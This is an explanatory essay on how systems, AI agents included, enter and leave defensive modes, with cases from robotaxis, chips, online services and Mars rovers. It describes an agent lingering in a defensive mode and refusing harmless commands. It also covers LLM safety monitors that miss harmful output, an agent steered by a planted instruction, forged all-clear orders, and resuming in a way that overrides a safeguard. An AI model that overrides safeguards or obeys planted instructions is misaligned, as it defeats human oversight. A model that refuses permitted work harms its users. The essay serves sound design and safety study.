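# Designing AI agents that can exit emergency or defensive modes

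## What a defensive mode is and what leaving it involves

A defensive mode is a restricted way of operating that a system enters after an alarm. A spacecraft in safe mode suspends its science and runs only its vital functions. A robot in a protective stop holds still, and an AI agent that encounters something resembling an attack may refuse to take any further steps. These modes limit harm while something may be wrong, and they are supposed to end. A system can enter one for a good reason, cause no damage while in it, and still fail because it does not resume normal operation.

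On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests a "confirmation check" from a human before the car moves. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, which piled up and left cars waiting at intersections for an answer. The Voice of San Francisco's report on a March 2026 city hearing lists 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars, and about 70 remote assistants on Waymo's staff. Even with all of them on shift, there would be more than eleven cars per assistant.

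The wait caused problems for other people. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because the cars could cross dark intersections, but a car that had stopped to request a check needed a person to release it, and there were too few people. Waymo had set up the checks during its early deployment. After the blackout, it began sending the cars information about regional outages, which mostly reduces how often they stop. The triage system for operational problems that Waymo described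 at the hearing is more relevant to cars that stop anyway.

### Four states

Four states are enough to describe the whole cycle: normal operation, the defensive mode, probation, and normal operation again. Probation is a period of limited operation in which the system does some of its work under closer watch. The transitions have different causes:

- An alarm moves the system from normal operation into the defensive mode.
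- Passing the exit condition moves it from the defensive mode into probation. The exit condition is a test, such as a timer, a measurement or a person's approval.
- A long enough run of trouble-free work moves it from probation to normal operation.
- A new alarm during probation sends it back to the defensive mode. This is a relapse, and the word also covers a system that reaches full operation and falls back soon afterwards.

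A software circuit breaker, a small component between an application and a remote service, is a simple example of a defensive mode with a built-in way out. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. While the breaker is "closed", requests go through and the breaker counts failures. Too many failures within a set period switch it to "open", where every request fails immediately and a timer runs. When the timer expires, the breaker becomes "half-open" and lets a limited number of requests through. A set number of successes in a row closes it, while a single failure opens it again and restarts the timer. The half-open state limits requests because a recovering service may be able to handle a few but fail again if it receives too many.

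A change of state mostly affects what the system is allowed to do, and much less what it is able to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between authority and capability. In its design, a monitor watches a learned controller and, when it can no longer show that relying on it is justified, switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller might brake, hover or keep to a low speed. The learned controller is as capable as before but has lost the authority to act, and leaving the mode means restoring that authority.

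Normal operation after an alarm is also not a rewind to the moment before it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, separates removing the immediate hazard from restoring the conditions for the task, and both of these from carrying on with the task. A robot that has dropped a part may be perfectly safe and have nothing left to assemble. (Clearing an alarm and restarting work are separate acts too, often on purpose.)

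Regulators of automated cars have concentrated on how a car enters a defensive mode rather than how it leaves. A car that can no longer drive itself must bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop on the shoulder or in its lane. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) reviews European, German, Swiss and American requirements and finds very little on what happens next. The EU allows the car to leave this condition only once its self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. But the rules don't cover how to handle a partial failure or remove a car whose fault persists.

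### Trigger, alarm and danger

The trigger, the alarm and the danger are easy to confuse. The trigger is the event that sets off the alarm and starts the defensive mode. The alarm is the signal a detector gives. The danger is whatever would cause harm if the system carried on as normal.

With a kitchen smoke detector, smoke, an alarm and danger can each occur without the other two. Burnt toast makes smoke without danger, and if the detector's battery is dead, there is no alarm either. Some detectors keep sounding after the smoke has cleared, when there is no longer any danger. A gas leak is dangerous, but a smoke detector doesn't detect gas.

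The same gaps open up when the thing under watch is a language model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that reads a model's output as it appears. Whether the output is really safe is unknown at that point. The monitor has only a score s for each step, for instance another model's estimate of the probability that the text so far is safe, and it compares this score with a fixed threshold λ:

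Φₜ = 1 if sₖ < λ for some step k ≤ t, and otherwise Φₜ = 0.

Φₜ = 1 means the alarm is on at step t. The monitor can flag safe output (a false alarm) or fail to flag unsafe output (a missed detection). Raising λ reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The monitor's performance depends heavily on the score it uses. Among conversations where people had deliberately tried to get harmful answers out of a model, a monitor using scores from the safety classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones.

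The formula also never resets Φ, so one low score at step 3 keeps it at 1 for every later step, however good the later scores are. Engineers call such an alarm latched, meaning that it stays on after the trigger has gone, until something resets it. That is fine if the only response is to cut off a bad answer. It is a poor fit for a system that should check the alarm and continue if nothing is wrong, because the formula does not include the result of the check.

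### When the alarm only means "unfamiliar"

Many AI systems carry a detector for unusual inputs. An out-of-distribution alarm is a warning that current inputs differ from those the system was built or trained for, whether or not they are dangerous. (The "distribution" is the statistical pattern of the training examples.)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways for an input to be unfamiliar. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs might receive a cartoon of a cat. The style is new, but "cat" is still the right answer, and the program may well give it. Or it might receive a picture of an airplane, for which it has no right answer. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is correct to go off in both cases, although only the airplane guarantees a mistake.

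The usual detectors don't measure unfamiliarity directly either. Some measure how far the input's internal representation is from those of the training examples, and others measure how unsure the model is about its answer. A model can be unsure about an ambiguous photo of an ordinary cat, so a familiar input can be mistaken for an unfamiliar one. Detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard distance measure could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats.

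The best evidence that unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily harmful comes from *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors on models that classify rows of tabular data. On one dataset, Adult Income, accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher on the shifted data than on the familiar data, yet twelve of the fifteen standard detectors raised the alarm essentially every time. Nguyen and colleagues' proposed detector correctly raised no alarm there, but it raised false alarms almost every time on a bank marketing dataset where accuracy had barely changed. They argue that no detector of this kind can be perfect, because harm depends on whether the data have moved towards the cases that the model gets wrong, and the detector reacts to movement in any direction.

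If the world has changed permanently but harmlessly, a system that stays in defensive mode until its inputs look familiar again will never leave it.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces an output. Everything it receives for one call is its context. A model cannot open a file or run a command by itself. A language-model agent can, because it also has a harness, the software that runs the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what goes into the model's context, which tools the model may call, how to recover from failures and when to stop.

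The agent works in a loop, which *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes step by step. The harness assembles the context and calls the model. The model's output is either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to read a file or search the web. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. When the context gets too long, the harness compacts it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, on the company's coding agent, mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

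An agent's defensive mode can be a setting in the harness, such as a blocked tool, which code can reverse. It can also be a pattern in the model's outputs, in which case there may be no setting to reverse. For example, a suspicious message enters the context at step 12, and at step 200 the message is still there and the model is still declining to act.

Long runs also give false alarms more chances. Suppose that a check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 300 steps the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. With a latched alarm, a quarter of perfectly safe runs would end in the defensive mode. (Schirmer and colleagues set their threshold using whole sequences, which keeps the total in check as long as later runs resemble those sequences.)

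### Leaving too early and staying too long

An agent can leave a defensive mode while the danger persists (premature exit) or stay in it after the danger has passed (lingering). The harms below are typical examples, not measurements.

| System | Premature exit | Lingering |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Resumes work with the fault still live; may run down its battery or lose contact, with no repair crew in reach | Loses observing time; may miss a flyby that will not come again |
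| Warehouse robot | Moves while a person is in its path, or with a bad grip on its load | Blocks an aisle and delays orders; may leave a load hanging |
| Coding agent | Runs commands while a planted instruction is still steering it; may delete or leak data | Leaves work unfinished and refuses harmless commands; may annoy its user into switching the checks off |

A machine in the physical world often creates risk, as well as delay, by staying in a defensive mode too long. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the industry's standard definition of a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk can still be large, and Kröger and Brettin point out that a car standing in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis of the Chinese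 company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, many of them in the middle of the road, according to police statements reported by Reuters (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars. The police spoke of a system failure and were still investigating, so this may have been a breakdown rather than a defensive mode, but a stationary car is equally exposed in either case. *Physical AI* notes a similar problem with robots, which can drop their loads or fall over when their power is cut.

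Late and premature exits need separate counts, because a system that never leaves its defensive mode never exits prematurely. Microsoft's guidance warns that a circuit breaker that stays open too long keeps returning errors after the fault is fixed, while one that moves to half-open too quickly can switch back and forth between states. A relapse suggests that the exit was premature but doesn't prove it, since the second alarm may also be false.

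### What standing down is not

An agent stands down when it leaves the defensive mode and resumes its task once the exit condition is met. This is easily confused with accepting shutdown, which AI safety researchers discuss far more. An agent that accepts shutdown stops working when an authorised person tells it to, whereas an agent that stands down does more than it did in the defensive mode. An agent could be good at one and bad at the other. An attacker can also abuse them differently, by forging a shutdown order to interrupt the agent's work or forging an all-clear to remove protection.

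Standing down also differs from correcting an ordinary mistake. A coding agent that misreads a file, notices and rewrites its patch has fixed an error without any alarm or change of mode. An agent that stands down may have made no error, because the alarm could have been correct when it was raised and become outdated as conditions changed.

For safety, the most important distinction is between standing down from a defensive mode and overriding a safeguard. The two can look identical from outside, because in both a restricted system starts acting again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives a two-part test for robots, which may resume only once the condition is resolved and authority is renewed. A system that resumes without meeting both parts has overridden its safeguard, even if the danger is gone. For example, suppose a robotaxi at a dark intersection waits twenty minutes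 for a reply, then drives on with a clear view of the crossing. It has stood down if its rules allow it to go after fifteen minutes with a clear view, but it has overridden a safeguard if they require a human answer.

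## Why a system stays stuck after the cause has gone

A robotaxi that needs a human answer before it can move stays where it is because of a rule. Other systems get stuck without such a rule because of a sustaining loop, which is feedback that keeps recreating the bad state after the trigger has gone. One of the simplest examples occurs inside computer chips. It is a fault rather than a defensive mode, but it shows why removing the cause of a problem may not end it.

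### Latch-up in a chip

Most digital chips use a technology called CMOS, which puts two complementary kinds of transistor side by side on one piece of silicon. In this layout, neighbouring regions of the silicon also form unintended "parasitic" transistors, which have no effect under normal conditions (Haseloff, 2000, *Latch-Up, ESD, and Other Phenomena*).

In a transistor of this type, a current into one terminal, the base, allows another current to flow through the device. The ratio of the second current to the first is the transistor's gain. Two parasitic transistors can end up connected so that the current through each one feeds the base of the other. Latch-up is what happens when this pair switches on and stays on:

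1. A pulse of excess voltage on a pin, or a high-energy particle, puts a current into the base of one transistor. (A particle does this by freeing electric charge along its track through the chip, according to IEEE's *Latch Up*.)
2. That transistor turns on and passes current into the base of the other.
3. The other transistor turns on and passes current back into the base of the first.
4. The current grows until both are fully on, and the pair is close to a short circuit between the power supply and ground.

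Latch-up requires the product of the two gains, β₁β₂, to be at least 1. A current i that enters the first base returns as β₁β₂i after one trip around the loop, and as (β₁β₂)ⁿi after n trips. If the gains are 2 and 0.4, the product is 0.8, so each trip returns less current than the last, and the current dies away once the pulse ends. If the gains are 2 and 0.6, the product is 1.2, and the current grows even without the pulse.

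The chipmaker onsemi lists this condition with two others. Something has to turn on both transistors, and the power supply has to provide more than the holding current, the smallest current that keeps the pair on. Below that level, too much of the current bypasses the bases through the surrounding silicon, and the transistors turn off.

Once the pair has latched, each transistor gets its base current from the other and the power supply provides the energy, so the trigger is no longer needed. A brief glitch can therefore cause latch-up that continues after the glitch ends, as Analog Devices' *Winning the Battle Against Latchup in CMOS Analog Switches* points out. Cutting the power ends latch-up because it takes the current below the holding level. When the power returns, neither base is receiving any current, so the pair stays off.

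A triggered pair does not get stuck if one of the three conditions fails, and the extra current then disappears with the trigger. According to onsemi, this is at least as likely as getting stuck, although many designers assume that only a power cut can stop the current. While the trigger lasts, the two cases can look the same from outside, since both raise the supply current.

### Fixes for latch-up

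Chip designers can weaken the loop by placing the two kinds of transistor further apart, which lowers the gain of the parasitic ones, although Haseloff notes that space and cost limit the distance. They can also surround sensitive areas with guard rings, strips of silicon connected to the supply or to ground that draw off most of the stray current before it reaches the other transistor. In some of its switches, Analog Devices puts a layer of insulating oxide between the two kinds of transistor. This removes the parasitic pair and therefore the loop.

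Guard rings can also help a chip leave the latched state. Ker and Lo (2003), in *Methodology on Extracting Compact Layout Rules for Latchup Prevention*, describe how suitable rings raise the holding voltage, the voltage that the latched pair needs to stay on. If the chip's supply is below this voltage, the latched state cannot last. However, wider rings take up more of the chip.

Limiting the current from outside the chip has a similar effect. Haseloff recommends a resistor in the supply line, ideally one that keeps the current below the holding level. The pair can still switch on, but it switches off by itself when the trigger ends. A resistor that allows more current than the holding level may save the chip from burning out but leaves it latched.

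The remaining option is to let latch-up happen and cut the power automatically. *Single Event Effect Hardness for the Front-end ASICs Applied in BGO Calorimeter* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a circuit that does this for DAMPE, a Chinese satellite that studies cosmic rays. The team expected about 22 latch-ups among 86 chips over three years. The normal current on a circuit board varied by less than 10 milliamps, but the smallest latch-up they saw added at least 25, so a simple threshold could separate the two. The circuit cuts the power within 100 microseconds after the current crosses the threshold. It also grounds the control signals, so current cannot enter the chips by another route while the power is off. Then it restores the power and returns the chips to their previous working mode. In laser tests, the circuit cleared latch-ups thousands of times without damage.

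Latch-up can be much harder to detect on newer chips. *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space* (Wang, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that a latch-up may add as little as 0.07 amps to the current of a processor that normally draws between 1.7 and 4.5 amps. Any fixed threshold will therefore either miss many latch-ups or flag a heavy workload as a fault. The paper's software looks for the extra current when the processor is idle, because the normal current is then much easier to predict. In more than 960 hours of tests, it caught every induced latch-up, with a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Detection has to be reasonably quick, since flight experiments show that heat damages a latched processor in about five minutes.

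### Metastable failures in online services

Large online services can get stuck in a similar way. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a distributed system (a group of computers that work together over a network) into a bad state, and the system stays there after the trigger has gone.

Brooker (2021), writing as an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives an example in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*. A short fault makes requests queue up for so long that clients, the programs that sent them, give up before the answers arrive. The clients keep sending requests and the servers keep completing them, but nobody is waiting for the results. The service does very well by the usual measure, requests processed, but its "goodput", the amount of useful work it does, is zero.

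The 2021 framework has three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, everything works, but a large enough trigger can tip the system into the third state, metastable failure. Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers for quick reuse, can handle 90% of the requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, and the overload continues.

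Bronson and colleagues consider the feedback loop, not the trigger, to be the root cause of such a failure. This is partly a choice of words, since the failure wouldn't have happened without a trigger, but it's useful because many different triggers can start the same loop. An engineer who fixes only the latest trigger leaves the system vulnerable to the others.

### How often this happens

Huang and colleagues looked for metastable failures in public incident reports, which numbered more than 600 according to slides from their talk (USENIX, 2022). They found 21 cases, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and added one from inside Twitter.

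The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours. The shortest lasted about ten minutes and the longest, at IBM, more than three days. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, triggered about 45% of the failures, and load spikes triggered about 35%. Many cases had more than one trigger. Retries, where a client sends a failed request again, helped sustain more than half of the failures.

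These figures are weak evidence of how common metastable failures are among outages in general. Companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, and the reports often leave out details, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. The ten-minute case may not belong in the set, because that system was running at 10–30% of its capacity and recovered once the trigger had gone. There is stronger evidence that metastable failures can be severe, since at least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable.

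### A retry example

Suppose that a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. When it is overloaded, every request fails and its client sends it a second time, so the service receives two attempts for each request. (Real services usually answer some requests even when overloaded, but the simplification makes the arithmetic easy.)

A brief spike raises the load to 1,100, which is above capacity. Requests start to fail, and retries double the traffic to 2,200 attempts a second. When the spike ends, the load returns to 700, but retries still double the traffic, and 1,400 attempts a second is too many. Requests keep failing, clients keep retrying, and the service stays overloaded at a load it handled easily a few minutes earlier.

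To end the overload, the operator has to cut the normal load below 500, so that even two attempts per request total less than 1,000. Cutting it from 700 to 600 would turn away one user in seven without ending the overload, because the service would still receive 1,200 attempts. Once the overload ends, requests succeed the first time and the retries stop, so the load can safely return to 700.

| Normal load per second | Attempts if healthy | Attempts if already overloaded | Result |
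|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 450 | 900 | Recovers or stays healthy |
| 700 | 700 | 1,400 | Stays in whichever state it was in |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,200 | Overloaded |

The overload begins above 1,000 but ends only below 500. This gap is called hysteresis, which means a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. Between 500 and 1,000, nobody can tell from the normal load alone whether the service is healthy or stuck. USENIX (2024) published slides on metastable failures that contain almost the same example, with a normal load of 750.

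Huang and colleagues give a general form of the lower threshold. If C is the capacity and w is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, the system is sure to recover when the normal load is below C/w. Here that is 1,000/2 = 500. With up to two retries per request, w would be 3 and the threshold about 333. If clients retry without limit, there is no load at which recovery is guaranteed. (Some loops reduce the capacity instead of adding load, and the full formula divides by a second factor for these.)

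Clients retry only after they time out, so retries take time to multiply, and a short trigger may end before the loop can sustain itself. Short timeouts help users when a fault is small, but they also leave engineers less time to remove the trigger before the loop can continue without it.

A real service also has a queue, and the queue's capacity can determine whether the service recovers. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients waited five seconds before retrying, up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck when the simulation ended half an hour later.

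A longer queue turns fewer requests away, but it probably also keeps the server stuck after the surge. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, and clients wait only 5, so the server spends its time on requests that clients have already given up on. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the time clients will wait.

### A more general definition

These examples all involve more load than the system has capacity for. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, HotNets workshop, 2025) proposes a definition that doesn't mention load. It compares two identical copies of a system, one starting in its normal initial state and the other in the state being tested. Both receive the same inputs forever.

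The suspect state is weakly metastable if the system can reach it through a finite series of inputs, and if there is some endless series of inputs for which the outputs of the two copies never stop differing. It is strongly metastable if such an endless series still exists after any further finite series of inputs. Ordinary inputs may bring the system back from a weakly metastable state, but only something outside the model, such as a restart, can end a strongly metastable one.

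Their retry model shows how small a strongly metastable system can be. A server handles three requests per round. When more than four are waiting, the excess requests time out and clients send up to three copies per round. After a single burst of eight requests, the queue empties within a few rounds, but after a burst of ten it never does. Each round, three copies replace the three requests the server removes, even if no client sends a new request.

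Farahbakhsh and colleagues also proved that a metastable state requires a feedback cycle, in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value. But a system can have a feedback cycle without getting stuck. An ordinary queue has one, because requests left over from one round are still waiting in the next, yet it drains when the load falls. Finding a loop in a design is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove there is a problem.

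The definition includes some harmless behaviour. One of the paper's examples is a simple switch that one input turns on and another turns off, which a designer might well want. People can use the definition to identify states that persist, but they still have to decide which of them are bad.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, explains where the loops come from: each part of the system tries to recover, and its efforts set back another part. For example, a client resends a request when it gets no answer, and the server works through its queue in order. Both behaviors are sensible, but the queue fills with copies of requests that the server has already answered, so newer requests wait too long and their clients resend them too.

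Their analysis favours changing the order of work over turning users away. If the server handles original requests before retries, clients get answers sooner and stop resending. Clients could instead wait longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff), though this adds delay. Brooker had doubts about similar proposals in the 2021 paper. Many services have no clear priority order among their requests, and special rules for overload give a system another mode that is hard to reason about. The second objection applies less to a rule that is always in force, such as handling originals first, than to one that switches on in an emergency.

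The 2026 paper also describes a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, so it didn't look like a steady overload. An operator who checked at the right moment could have thought the system had recovered.

### Integrator windup

A system can also stay in the wrong state for a long time without a loop that sustains it. Integrator windup is a standard problem in control engineering, and it works like this. Many controllers add up past errors as well as reacting to the current one. For a room heater, the controller might calculate the power u as

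u = Kₚe + I,

where e is the target temperature minus the actual temperature, Kₚ is a constant, and I is the integral term, which grows at a rate Kᵢe. The integral term corrects small errors that persist. It causes trouble when the heater reaches its limit, or saturates, because the error then continues however much power the controller requests.

Suppose Kₚ is 10% of full power per degree and Kᵢ is 1% per degree per minute. Someone leaves a window open for an hour, and the room stays at 15°C with a target of 20°C. The error is 5 degrees for 60 minutes, so the integral term I grows from zero to 300%, even though the heater cannot exceed 100%. Then someone closes the window, and the room quickly warms to 22°C and stays there. The error is now −2 degrees, so the current-error term is −20%, and I falls by 2% a minute. The heater stays at full power until I drops below 120%, which takes 90 minutes.

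During those 90 minutes the controller is working against the error, but it has to work off a large stored quantity first. Unlike latch-up, this delay will end without outside help, but it may not end soon enough for the people in the overheated room or for a machine with a safety limit.

Engineers have several fixes. Clamping stops the integral term from growing while the heater is at its limit and the error would push it further. Back-calculation drains the term continuously, using the difference between the power v that the heater delivers and the power u that the controller requests:

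dI/dt = Kᵢe + (v − u)/T.

A smaller time constant T makes the term decay faster. With T at two minutes, the term would settle at 60% while the window was open, instead of climbing to 300%. A third option is to reset the term when the controller changes mode, so that an old error doesn't affect the new mode.

### Weakening the loop or draining the store

Freeing a stuck system requires weakening the loop that keeps it stuck or draining what has built up. Guard rings on a chip and limits on retries weaken the loop. Cutting a chip's power drains the current, and clearing a queue drains the backlog. Turning away enough users can do both. Removing the trigger does neither, although engineers often try it first and usually have to do it at some point to keep the system from getting stuck again.

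Huang and colleagues' case from Twitter suggests that weakening the loop may not be enough to restore a system. Under a heavy test load, a service's queues grew and filled its memory. The software spent more time clearing memory, which slowed it down and made the queues longer. Engineers reduced the load three times, and the share of successful requests eventually stopped falling. But it stayed below its target for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

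Online services differ from chips in where the loop is. One switch can cut all the current to a latched chip, although Wang and colleagues warn that a mere reboot may leave some of the charge behind. An online service's loop also runs through its clients, which keep resending requests after the servers restart. A restart can even make things worse. In a 2017 incident with the database Apache Cassandra, restarting the servers one after another triggered the failure, because each restarted server had to catch up on the work it had missed, while the others carried its load.

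Software may also save the state that keeps it stuck and reload it after a restart. The DAMPE circuit can safely restore a chip's working mode, because the mode is only a group of settings and the harmful current has gone. But a server that reloads its old queue also restores its backlog, and an agent that restarts with the same context still has whatever made it refuse.

A chip's holding voltage depends mainly on its layout, and designers can measure it on a test bench, but the load at which a service will recover depends on its software, its waiting times and its clients' behaviour, all of which can change from week to week. Brooker describes how a team can gradually make recovery harder. Adding retries lowers the daily error rate, so a team that watches only that rate will keep adding them, and each addition lowers the load at which the service could recover from an overload.

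## Watchdogs, reboots and spacecraft safe mode

A frozen computer can't restart itself, and on an uncrewed spacecraft nobody is there to press a reset button. Engineers so add a watchdog timer, a counter that usually runs in separate hardware. It counts down from a set value, and working software regularly sends a signal that restarts the countdown. If no signal arrives before the count reaches zero, the timer resets the computer.

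Suppose a control program sends the signal once per pass through its main loop, which normally takes 100 milliseconds, and the watchdog resets the computer after 150 milliseconds without a signal. This catches a program that hangs. But a plain watchdog would miss a bug that makes the program skip most of its work and finish each pass in 2 milliseconds, because the signals still arrive in time. A windowed watchdog also rejects signals that come too early. With a window from 80 to 150 milliseconds, a signal after 2 milliseconds causes a reset.

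Either type checks only the timing of a signal, so it can miss a failure when the part of the software that sends the signal is working but other parts are stuck. This seems to have happened on NASA's Curiosity rover in February 2013. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a memory fault hung several software tasks, and the main computer could no longer turn off for regular battery recharges. A watchdog should have forced a reboot, but the software kept restarting the countdown. A window would have helped only if the signals had come at the wrong times. The rover's engineers later added a watchdog that limits how long the computer can stay on.

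### Reboot loops and escalation

A reboot clears the computer's working memory and restarts the software from a stored copy. This fixes faults that exist only in working memory, such as a bit flipped by radiation. If the cause is a bad file, a bug or a damaged part, the fault returns after each restart and triggers another reset, a cycle called a reboot loop.

Repeated reboots quickly become less useful. Suppose that 95% of a computer's faults are temporary, that each reboot clears a temporary fault nine times out of ten, and that no reboot clears a persistent one. The chance that a fault is persistent is 5% at first, 34% after one failed reboot, 84% after two and 98% after three. A fourth reboot would almost certainly be a waste of time, so designers usually set up a series of stronger responses:

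| Step | What it can clear | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one process | Errors in that program's memory | Errors in the operating system or in shared data |
| Reboot the computer | Errors anywhere in working memory | Bad files, bugs, damaged hardware |
| Switch to backup hardware | Faults in the main computer | Bugs, if the backup runs the same software |
| Load a minimal software image | Faults in optional programs and stored data | Faults in the few parts it still uses |
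| Wait for help | Nothing by itself | Everything, until people intervene |

The order varies between systems, and some have steps in between. *Curiosity Performs Warm Reset*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, describes a reset that returns the flight software to its initial state.

The computer needs a count of recent reboots that survives each reboot, or it will never move past the second step. It also needs a rule for clearing the count. If the count returns to zero as soon as start-up finishes, a fault that appears ten minutes later can keep the computer rebooting forever. If the count never clears, a few unrelated faults over several years could trigger a drastic response to a minor problem.

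In the 2013 incident, Curiosity's watchdog timers never ran out, so people had to escalate. Within 16 hours of the first error message, controllers bypassed the flight software and switched the rover to its backup computer. Otherwise it could have lost power within three to six days. The backup had the same software and the same kind of memory, so nobody could be sure it would last. Mars was also about to pass behind the Sun, which would cut off contact for 25 Martian days. The engineers eventually got the main computer working again by isolating the bad half of its flash memory, which keeps its contents without power.

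### Mars Pathfinder

After NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed in 1997, its computer began to reset unexpectedly. Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, gives an account from the leader of its flight software team. The computer ran many tasks and let urgent ones interrupt less urgent ones. Eight times a second, a scheduling task set up data transfers and a distribution task delivered the results. The resets came from a conflict over a lock, which allows only one task at a time to use a shared resource:

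1. A low-priority task for the weather instrument took the lock.
2. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. The high-priority distribution task needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not finish and release the lock.
5. The scheduling task started the next cycle, found that the distribution task had missed its deadline, and declared an error that reset the computer.

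Programmers call this priority inversion, because an urgent task ends up waiting for less urgent ones.

*Mars Rover Experience with Threads*, a popular retelling, attributes the resets to a watchdog timer, whereas Reeves describes one task checking on another. In both accounts, a missed deadline leads to a reset. Each reset cancelled the rest of the day's activities but kept the data already in memory. The lander then worked normally until the same timing recurred, which could happen only when it was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy.

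The resets limited the damage, but people had to find the cause. The team ran the same activities repeatedly on a computer in the lab while a tool recorded what each task was doing. According to *Priority Inversion* (Reeves, 1999), they reproduced and diagnosed the fault in less than 18 hours. They fixed it by turning on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task that holds a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. This required changing only one setting, but it affected every lock of that kind, so the team tested the change extensively before updating the software on Mars.

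The engineers had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it then. They gave it a low priority, partly because they knew the spacecraft could recover from a reset. Reeves still thinks that was right, and the landing software was certainly more urgent. But a dependable reset can make it easier to leave a known fault in place.

### Spirit

Spirit, a NASA rover that landed on Mars in January 2004, had a fault that a reset did not clear. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace it to the software that managed files in flash memory, which kept a directory of the files in working memory and never freed the directory space used for deleted files. On January 21, the rover's 18th Martian day (or sol), a batch of new files needed more working memory than was left. Because of a wrong setting, the rover suspended the task that was writing the files, instead of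 reporting an error. A health check found the suspended task and forced a reset.

The first few resets were hours apart, because each one followed an attempt to create a file. From about sol 19 the rover was resetting in a continuous loop. At every start-up, the software rebuilt the directory from flash and used up the memory again. The next attempt to create a file suspended a task, and the health check forced another reset.

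The designers had allowed for repeated resets. The software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two resets and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern, so that controllers had time to send commands. It also alternated between stored copies of itself, in case one was corrupt. Switching copies could not help here, because every copy read the same directory from flash.

The loop also drained the rover's batteries. The suspended task held a lock that the shutdown procedure needed, so the rover stayed on overnight. On sol 21, separate hardware disconnected the batteries to protect them.

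That day, the team regained control with a command for "crippled mode", which tells the software to ignore flash and create an empty file system in working memory. Hardware processes the command directly, so it works even if the software does not. The rover could then start and shut down normally, but the setting disappeared whenever the power went off, so the team had to restore it every morning. On sol 27 they deleted old files, after which the rover could start normally without crippled mode. They erased and rebuilt the whole flash file system on sol 32, and science resumed the next day.

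Reeves and Neilson think NASA might have lost the mission without crippled mode. In April 2004, the team updated the software so that the rover would enter this mode by itself after multiple resets. The original design counted resets but used the count only to adjust the delay and choose a software copy, neither of which removed the bad directory.

### Safe mode and the return to service

Spacecraft safe mode protects the whole vehicle, not just its computer. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey give the usual definition in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*: the spacecraft turns off non-essential equipment and holds an orientation in which it has enough power, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands. This lets it survive until people on the ground have diagnosed the problem.

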